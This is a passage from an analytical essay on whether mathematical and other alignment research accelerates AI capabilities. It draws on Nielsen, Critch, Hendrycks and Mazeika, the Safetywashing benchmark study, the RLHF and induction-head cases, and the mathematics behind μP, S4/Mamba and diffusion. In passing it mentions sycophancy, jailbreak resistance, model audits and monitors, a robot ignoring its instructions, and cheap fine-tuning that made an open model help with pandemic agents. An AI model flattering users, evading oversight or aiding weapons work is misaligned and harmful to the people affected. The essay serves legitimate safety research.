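The episode does give some evidence about whether people can do the sorting. The researchers who knew this mathematics best did not trust themselves to predict which insights were harmless, although a reliable test would have spared them much of the burden of secrecy. An outside funder choosing between branches of mathematics would know less than they did.

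### Alignment as a selling point

Even interval arithmetic, Soares's model of a harmless result, can have a commercial effect, because an engineer who knows the largest possible error can use a computer for a job in which an unexpectedly large error would do too much harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues similarly that alignment as a whole makes AI more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which helps companies attract more money and talent and build more powerful systems sooner. One of his examples is RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences between its outputs and contributed to ChatGPT's success.

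Even mathematics that makes no model more capable could have this side effect, because the effect is indirect. For example, a theorem might let a company certify that its medical system will never recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug. The system would be no more capable, but hospitals that had refused to buy it might change their minds, and the company could spend the revenue on training its next model. Interpretability may have a similar effect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions assessments in which the law requires decisions to be explainable, so a method of explaining a model's decisions could open up a market.

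Nielsen also doubts that alignment removes the main danger. He worries about the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, whether or not the system stays under control. A system that understands biology deeply enough to produce new medicines might also design a virus that kills most of humanity. Its developers can train it to refuse, but other people can build or modify one that doesn't. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, even a clearly positive safety margin is worth less than it appears.

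In a discussion of *ASI existential risk*, one reader replied that the defences Nielsen prefers only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes similarly argued that alignment is the goal if a single system comes to dominate all the others. Nielsen answers that alignment is a subsidiary goal even then, and one that companies will pay for anyway. He admits that the effects are complicated, because he thinks alignment work has probably brought a single dominant system closer in time while making it less likely that one will ever emerge.

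The claim that companies will pay for alignment anyway is a problem for his argument. If a company would have hired someone else to do the same work, a mathematician's decision to accept or refuse it barely changes *a* or *c*. The work is then a poor use of the mathematician's time, but not very harmful. Both the harm and the benefit to alignment are larger when nobody else would have done the work.

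Nielsen advises people to avoid doing what the market wants. Taken literally, this advice counts less against agent foundations than against most alignment research, since companies have shown little interest in buying theorems about idealised agents. But that would change if the theorems became good enough to certify real products. They would then bring commercial benefits at about the same time as they helped alignment, whichever branch of mathematics they came from. The size of those commercial benefits would depend on how far distrust is holding back sales and investment, which Nielsen does not estimate.

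### Limits, audits and trust

Some useful mathematics describes what systems cannot do, which seems to give engineers nothing to build. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, lists several questions of this sort in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, including how to measure the amount of optimisation inside a system and whether a powerful optimiser could inherently affect only a limited domain. One model for this research is the Church–Turing thesis, which helped people understand the limits of computing as well as its potential. A theorem that put an upper bound on a system's power to optimise would not show how to increase that power.

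Limits can still help builders by ruling out methods that can't work. Suppose a program has to sort four different numbers by comparing them two at a time. The numbers could be in any of 24 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders, and no method can always succeed with fewer than five. A programmer who knows this proof will stop looking for a method that never needs more than four comparisons, even though the proof contains no sorting method. Someone who wants to go faster will look for a method that does more than compare pairs.

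So a limit on AI systems could have a small *c*, but probably not one guaranteed to be zero. Its *a* may be modest too. A proof that no test can catch every dangerous system would give developers a valuable reason not to rely on testing alone, but they would still need another way to make a system safe. Such results are good counterexamples to the claim that all useful alignment mathematics has a large side effect, but they don't show that a theory able to align an AI could do without the constructive part.

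Another reply is that knowing what a system does is different from knowing how to improve it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher, imagines developers auditing what a model has learned before they deploy it. If they found a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard the model and try again. An audit that returned only "pass" or "fail" would give a competitor very little information about how to build a better model.

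However, if the tools behind the audit can show why a model pursues the wrong goal, they can probably also show why it gets a calculation wrong. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* observes that models nobody understands are harder to use and improve as well as riskier to rely on, which suggests that understanding them will improve both safety and capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares still supports interpretability but asks researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. They could still share it freely with people at other organisations who had committed not to use it for that purpose. He acknowledges that this would slow the research.

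Finally, some overlap comes from the purpose of alignment. Fixing a delivery robot that sometimes ignores its instructions makes it more valuable to customers. If that added value counts as a side effect, successful alignment research will almost always have one, and requiring *c* to be zero would rule out funding it.

This part of *c*, like the training of students, cancels out between two projects that have it equally. Suppose one group of mathematicians proves that a simple monitor will always stop the robot when it disobeys, and another makes the robot equally trustworthy by developing a theory of how it learns. Only the theory of learning would also help an engineer train a more capable robot.

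## The view that projects should be compared one by one

A theorem about agents might help someone check that an AI system treats people fairly, or help someone else build a better planner. Critch (2020) argues in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that arbitrary contributions to agent foundations are not necessarily helpful, but that contributions aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. On this view, safety should be judged for each project rather than for the field as a whole. The difficulty is estimating *a* and *c* for each one.

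### A test for safety research

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a test that researchers can apply to their own work. Safety papers usually report that a new method improves some measure of safety, and the paper proposes that they also report the method's effect on general capabilities. For example, researchers who start from model A might produce model B, which is safer and no more capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable. C's overall effect is unclear, because a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage.

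To apply the test, researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety goal, such as detecting anomalies (inputs unlike anything in the training data). They then measure its effect on something that correlates with general capability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs or the score in a video game. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers can also require that capabilities stay roughly the same.

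Anomaly detection shows why the second step matters. Ordinary image classifiers detect anomalies better as they become more accurate, so a team could report progress on safety after building a more accurate classifier. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also show that a method can improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

They describe the aim loosely as improving a ratio of safety to capabilities, but ranking projects by ratio can give a different order from subtracting capabilities from safety. In the earlier example of three projects, Y's ratio is 9/0.2, or 45, while X has no side effect and so an infinite ratio. A funder who ranked by ratio would choose X, although Y adds more to the safety margin. The safety and capabilities measurements also use different units. Nobody knows how many months of alignment research a five-point gain in anomaly detection is worth, so a method can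 pass the test even if its *c* exceeds its *a*.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the models that others build. This is good advice about where to spend effort, but building a model that others were about to build anyway would do little harm.

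The test can also help people redesign a project before it starts. In the forum series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks recommends working on honesty instead of truthfulness. A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it believes. One way to make a model more truthful is to teach it more facts, which is capability research, but a model can become more honest without learning any new facts. Work on honesty may still have a side effect, because developers could use knowledge uncovered by a lie detector. A mathematician could narrow a project in the same way, by asking when a network's outputs depart from its beliefs and leaving aside how training could make those beliefs more accurate. This would lower *c* only if the first problem can be solved without the second.

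### Critch's ratings

Critch's 2020 post scores ten areas of AI research by how much contributions to them would help existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. It also scores each area's educational value and how neglected it was. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. They draw on the two years he spent on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, in which he and Krueger reviewed 29 research directions and discussed how each might lower or raise the risk. These are his scores out of ten for five of the areas.

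| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Agent foundations and computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, are the most theoretical of these. Critch thinks agents deserve close study because there will be so many of them. If society performs an AI operation a million times and wants to be 55% sure that none ends in disaster, each one must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe. But he also thinks people could misuse the theory. A very good account of human decisions might let advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that is bad for humanity.

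He advises applying the theory to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability, and being wary of using it to speed up machine learning in general. He values interpretability partly because institutions that can inspect one another's AI systems may find it easier to cooperate. His bounded version of Löb's theorem bears on this kind of cooperation. Unlike MIRI in 2018, he sees no need for great secrecy, because fundamental theoretical results are hard to communicate even when researchers try to.

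Social choice gets a higher score because of its expected effect on regulation. Governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible. Companies can easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the algorithms needed to meet it are ten years away, but this is much harder if the algorithms already exist. Daniel Filan, another researcher, objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, for instance when established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Research that makes such demands easier to meet would do little for safety.

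Preference learning, which includes RLHF, scores only 1. Critch expects companies to use it mainly to make products that people want and advertisements that they click on. He also thinks that alignment work in general brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties. So his scores don't estimate *a* − *c* as defined here. Work can shorten alignment research considerably and still score badly, because he thinks most of the danger comes from interactions among many people and many AI systems.

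In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led work on RLHF at OpenAI, questioned the low score for robustness. Critch assumes that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. The research might lead it to release a system that scores 60 for reliability and 40 for speed instead of 50 on each, and the public would get a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how companies behave.

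Even a funder who accepts all of Critch's values learns little about a particular theorem from the score of 3 for agent foundations, because Critch expects results to vary so much across work in that area.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgements with measurements. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They used a four-step method to test whether scores on well-known safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, mostly reflect how capable a model is.

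1. Make a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which include school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights *w*, one for each benchmark and with squares that add up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
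3. Give each model a capabilities score, which is its weighted total. For model *i* the score is the sum of *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ over all benchmarks *j*.
4. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means safer. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these results and the capabilities scores.

The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, so one number summarises their capabilities fairly well. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties it equals

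1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 4 for safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call any correlation under 40% low. Some of their main results for chat models are below.

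| What a high score is meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Progress in supervising AI that knows more than people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with deliberately difficult text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
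| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. The correlations with computing power used in training were similar, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

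The results support the view that whole research areas are too broad a unit of comparison. ANLI and GCG both test adversarial robustness, but ANLI scores rise with capabilities while GCG scores fall slightly. In machine ethics, more capable models score higher on moral knowledge but worse on the two measures of behaviour.

Even two ways of measuring the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Let *C* be its stated confidence and *p* the proportion of answers it gets right at that level. The Brier score, for which lower is better, can be split into two averages:

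Brier score = average of (*p* − *C*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the first part alone. In this case, simple algebra was enough to separate calibration, a safety property, from accuracy, a capability, because both already had exact definitions.

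These correlations describe how models differ from one another. They don't directly measure what a new safety method does to a model, so they aren't estimates of *c*. A method might make a model avoid misconceptions without improving it in any other way, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capabilities. A high correlation mainly suggests that *a* is small, because the problem will probably shrink as models improve whether or not anyone works on it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse with scale. A low correlation, however, doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

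Their claim that intuition is a poor guide deserves some caution. It rests largely on plausible arguments for and against each area, and they had no forecasts to check against the results. They themselves considered the negative correlation for knowledge about weapons too obvious to need an argument. They also recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change, and their sample of chat models, from 2024 or earlier, is now old.

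### Why a theorem has no score

The method correlates numbers that vary from model to model. A theorem is equally true whichever model an engineer uses, so it provides no such numbers.

Researchers could wait until somebody turns the theorem into a method, then apply the method to several models and measure the results. But the results would cover only that method, and would not show whether another engineer could use the same theorem to train models faster. The theorem would probably be public by then as well. Ren and colleagues' approach can't even be used to score some research that is much closer to practice. They left out transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

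For work without experiments, researchers can answer the questions behind Hendrycks and Mazeika's test in words. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, includes a completed questionnaire on whether the work helps research towards general goals such as reasoning, planning, optimisation or recursive self-improvement, and whether any gain in safety comes from advancing other capabilities. According to the paper's answers, the work hastens general abilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might, though bad actors could perhaps use it to give different AI systems conflicting aims.

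Answers like this give critics something specific to dispute, but the researchers are assessing their own work. The questions would also flag most of agent foundations, because that field is about optimisation and planning. A theorem that limits what an optimiser can do and a theorem that shows how to build a better one could both get the answer "yes". To tell them apart, a reviewer has to consider who would use each theorem, which is the kind of verbal argument Ren and colleagues wanted to avoid.

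### RLHF

Past cases are another source of evidence, since they show how side effects came about. RLHF is the one that people argue about most. Christiano and others published the method in 2017 as alignment research. People looked at pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A second model learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways that scored well. If two clips have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

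1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Statisticians had used this formula since the 1950s, so the side effects of RLHF did not come from a new theorem.

Christiano's first attempt to apply the method to language models, in mid-2017, did not look promising. A larger team at OpenAI completed a version in 2019, and others later turned it into a product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, a model trained in this way, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

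Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the simple method working so that people could see where it failed and move on to harder problems. More ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. One is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

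He also argued that the side effect was small. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He thought even this harm was partly offset, because holding back useful systems now would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later.

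A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the post greatly understated RLHF's effect. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that this led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capability-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He also recalled that defenders of RLHF used to say the work might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was bound to happen.

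Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undone. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that the leader of the team he believed had built it would have done this or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that this person was also motivated by safety, so what they would have done was poor evidence of what everyone else would have done.

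The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. Other commenters on the RLHF post pointed out that the two models might also differ in their training data. The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF. He thought it behaved too badly to be commercially viable, but others thought Microsoft had trained it poorly. Average quality may also be the wrong measure, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

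The gap narrowed as the argument went on. The critic had been counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that this might be right and estimated that the increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while the critic put it at 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI research. These are guesses, but even the highest is far below the two years that AGI moved in the earlier example of serial research.

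Another commenter on the same post argued that the alignment researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or differently, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. His answer seems right. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without the alignment researchers, both its *a* and its *c* come from having it two years early. But participants in the discussion gave several estimates of *c*, in days or weeks, and none of *a*. Without an estimate of *a*, nobody can tell whether the project increased the safety margin.

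### Induction heads and H3

The second case started with interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic found that transformers contain components they called induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway" coming next. The finding explained part of how existing models work, and did not make any model better.

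In December 2022 another group published H3, a language model design in the S4 line of architectures. These are state space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every word with every other, so they can handle longer texts. The designers made a small test of whether a model could do what induction heads do. Earlier state space models did badly on it, so the designers added a mechanism for remembering particular words and comparing them with later ones. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of interpretability helping capability research, a danger that had been mostly theoretical until then.

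It is hard to say how much difference the finding made. The designers already knew that state space models were worse than transformers at language, and they could have discovered the weakness in other ways, such as by examining which words the models got wrong. Interpretability probably saved them some time, and *c* depends on how much time it saved and on whether H3 brought powerful AI any closer. A commenter on the case study doubted that H3 did. Other designers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as the commenter knew, none of those improvements had reached the best models or kept working at larger scale. Whether that remained true depends on how later models in the S4 line fared.

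Another commenter on the same case study replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. This commenter knew of only one new alignment method from it, steering a model by adding to its internal activations, and of many more papers that used interpretability for capabilities. If both commenters were right, *a* and *c* had both been close to zero up to then. The first commenter added that each case provides little evidence because so few improvements last, but that a single lasting improvement could have a very large effect.

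The two cases would have had different results on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Hendrycks and Mazeika had singled out training on users' preferences as likely to advance capabilities, since users prefer smarter models. The work on induction heads would have passed easily, because it changed no model and so had no effect on accuracy. A theorem is much more like this second case. To foresee the side effect of the work on induction heads, a funder in 2022 would have had to know that people designing state space models could use the same kind of test.

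## How far AI progress has depended on new mathematics

The work on induction heads could bring powerful AI closer only if designs like H3 matter to AI progress. Similarly, a theorem could do so only if the work it contributes to matters to AI progress. Beren's claim that capability research can do without more mathematics is partly historical, so people can check it against past AI progress.

Researchers usually attribute AI progress to compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), data and algorithms. They measure an algorithmic improvement by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance, so a tenfold gain means a tenth of the compute is needed.

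### Compute, data and algorithms

For the most capable models, compute has mattered most. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicts a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute used to train the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while efficiency gains shared by all developers had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of 7.5. Among all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score, partly because some developers get much more out of small models than others do. The regression can't separate better algorithms from better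 data, so the factor of 7.5 includes gains from both.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, and found that most were worth less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the Transformer design itself, made it 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

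They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extended to 2023 levels of compute, this trend accounted for most of the missing efficiency. Because the gains multiply, the last column of this table shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
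| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the true gap might be smaller.

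Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by combining the public model designs of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years. At their largest compute budget, the newer datasets gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer designs a gain of 3.7. Their models were also very small, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large ones. They add that the main value of better designs may have been to make large training runs possible, by preventing breakdowns that never occur in small runs.

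A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from a single comparison. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a fall by a factor of about 600. The post's author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, code tuned to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8.

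The overall rate of progress is very uncertain too. Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data together reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. These studies mostly leave out reinforcement learning after pretraining, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

### Whether theory came before the large gains

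An algorithmic gain doesn't have to involve new mathematics. The Transformer's designers at Google wanted a network that could process all the words of a text at once during training. Their network decides how much attention one word should pay to another by calculating

*q*·*k* / √*d*,

where *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that represent the two words. They divided by √*d* because a sum of *d* independent products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has variance *d*, so the scores would otherwise grow with the length of the lists. This is material for a first course in probability. People learned that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale by training models, and no theorem had told them to expect it.

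The better balance of model size and data came from experiment as well. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *P*/*N*^α + *Q*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the other symbols are constants. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so anyone who knows calculus can find the *N* and *D* that minimise the loss for a given amount of compute. If α and β are equal, both should grow as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. The rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020 recommended about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, largely because they had fitted it to models that were too small. Theories of why the loss follows such curves came after the curves.

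Improvements in data needed even less theory. Some developers now train a classifier to predict which web pages will improve a model, then test whether those pages do. Reinforcement learning relies on older theory. In 1992, Ronald Williams published the basic formula now used to apply it to language models, long before any were capable enough for this to be useful. But Beren argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance.

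So theory mostly followed the large gains, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond the Black Box*, their survey of the theory of language models, that it still lags well behind the engineering. This could mean that capability research has little use for mathematics, or only that few mathematicians had tried to help. As late as May 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported in *How Math Reveals the Bleeding Edge of AI* that mathematicians were only beginning to give AI substantial attention. Some methods owe a great deal to mathematics, however, and four of them show what it can contribute.

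### Infinitely wide networks and the learning rate

Developers have to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. A rate that is too low makes training slow, and one that is too high makes it unstable. The best rate depends on the size of the network, and developers want to avoid testing ten rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

In a layer that takes *n* numbers as input, each of size about 1, each output is a sum of *n* products, one for each input. At the start of training the weights are random, with size about 1/√*n*. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum has size about √*n* × 1/√*n* = 1, whatever the width *n*. During training, Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η in the direction that reduces the error. The effects of these *n* changes on the output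 add up instead of cancelling, giving a total of about η*n*. To keep this total the same at every width, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.008, a network of width 4,096 should use 0.0005.

That rule applies to the inner layers. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the complete set of rules, called the maximal update parametrisation or μP, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They classified how a network can behave as its width goes to infinity. In one class of limits, the network's internal features hardly change during training, so the limit is a poor model of real networks. Under μP, the features keep changing by a useful amount at any width.

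Some of this mathematics is old. The laws for sums of random numbers go back centuries, and Radford Neal studied infinitely wide networks in the 1990s. But μP also relied on new theorems. Yang's Tensor Programs papers gave a general method for finding the infinite-width limit of almost any network design. Earlier researchers had worked out these limits case by case.

The application followed quickly. For *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and reused them for one with 6.7 billion. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the tuning took about 7% of the compute that a single full training run of the larger model would have taken.

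μP has since spread. The Falcon-H1 language models of 2025 used a version of it, and Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025), in *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, extended it to models that use only some of their parameters for each word, a design common among the largest models. But its benefits have limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust another setting. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), a test on models of records of user activity, μP more than halved the drift in the best learning rate across model sizes. The ordinary method still gave a lower loss at every size.

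Developers can also choose learning rates without the theory of infinite-width limits. Patel and Han had no settings to copy for most of their designs, so they tested learning rates on a few small models and fitted a curve. The theory does, however, reduce the compute needed for the search and give a reason to trust the answer.

### Legendre polynomials in S4 and Mamba

A state space model such as H3 keeps a running summary of fixed size, however long the text is. In 2020 Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues worked out how to compute this summary using the polynomials that Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced in the 1780s. These polynomials are orthogonal, so each one captures information about a signal that the others do not. A few coefficients can therefore hold a good approximation of everything the model has received so far.

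Let *f*(*t*) be the input at time *t*. The first coefficient is the average so far, and the second measures whether the input has tended to rise or fall:

*h*₀ = (1/*t*) ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) d*s*

*h*₁ = (1/*t*) ∫₀ᵗ √3(2*s*/*t* − 1) *f*(*s*) d*s*

Differentiating both with respect to *t* gives

d*h*₀/d*t* = (*f* − *h*₀)/*t*

d*h*₁/d*t* = (√3*f* − √3*h*₀ − 2*h*₁)/*t*.

The right-hand sides contain only the current input and the stored coefficients, so a model can update its summary without rereading the text. Further coefficients follow the same pattern, and together the equations define a matrix.

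Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré used this matrix in S4 in 2021 and found a fast way to compute with it. In related experiments, replacing a random matrix with this one raised a model's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%. This comparison isolates the effect of a piece of mathematics unusually well, though the task was easy.

Researchers then dropped most of the polynomial theory. In 2023 Gu and Dao published Mamba, whose main innovation is to let the input control what the model remembers and forgets. For language, Mamba starts with a diagonal matrix with the entries −1, −2, −3 and so on. The first two are the diagonal coefficients of *h*₀ and *h*₁ in the equations above, and nothing else from those equations remains. The theory helped researchers find a family of designs that they could later simplify by experiment.

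Mamba's basic layer also borrows from H3, and its use in larger models partly answers the doubt about whether this line of work would scale. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of 2025 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, announced in December 2025 with larger versions to follow in 2026, combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers from the Transformer. The Mamba layers mainly make the models faster and reduce memory use on long texts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that linear models, which like Mamba keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, were still worse than Transformers at retrieving information at 8 billion parameters. This may be why developers keep some attention layers.

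### Reversed random processes in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it gradually. The mathematics describes how to run a random process backwards. Suppose that noise slowly corrupts an image *x* according to

d*x* = *f* d*t* + *g* d*W*,

where *f* is a steady drift, d*W* is a small random disturbance and *g* is its strength. In 1982 the control theorist Brian Anderson showed that the same process in reverse obeys

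d*x* = (*f* − *g*² ∇log *p*(*x*)) d*t* + *g* d*W*,

with time running backwards. Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the noisy images at that moment. The developer chooses *f* and *g*, so the only unknown is ∇log *p*(*x*), called the score, which points towards more probable images.

A network can learn the score by learning to remove noise. If *y* is an original *x* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

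score at *y* = (average original, given *y* − *y*) / σ².

For example, suppose the original is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is 1. If the noisy value *y* is 2, the average original is 1, because half the variance of *y* comes from the noise. The score is then (1 − 2)/1 = −1, so values just below 2 are more probable.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015, drawing on statistical physics rather than Anderson's equation. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used them to produce high-quality images. Later that year Yang Song and colleagues showed that this method and a rival one were both versions of Anderson's equation, which led to new ways of generating images. Theory therefore came both before and after the practical success. By 2021 diffusion models were producing better images than the adversarial networks that had led image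 generation.

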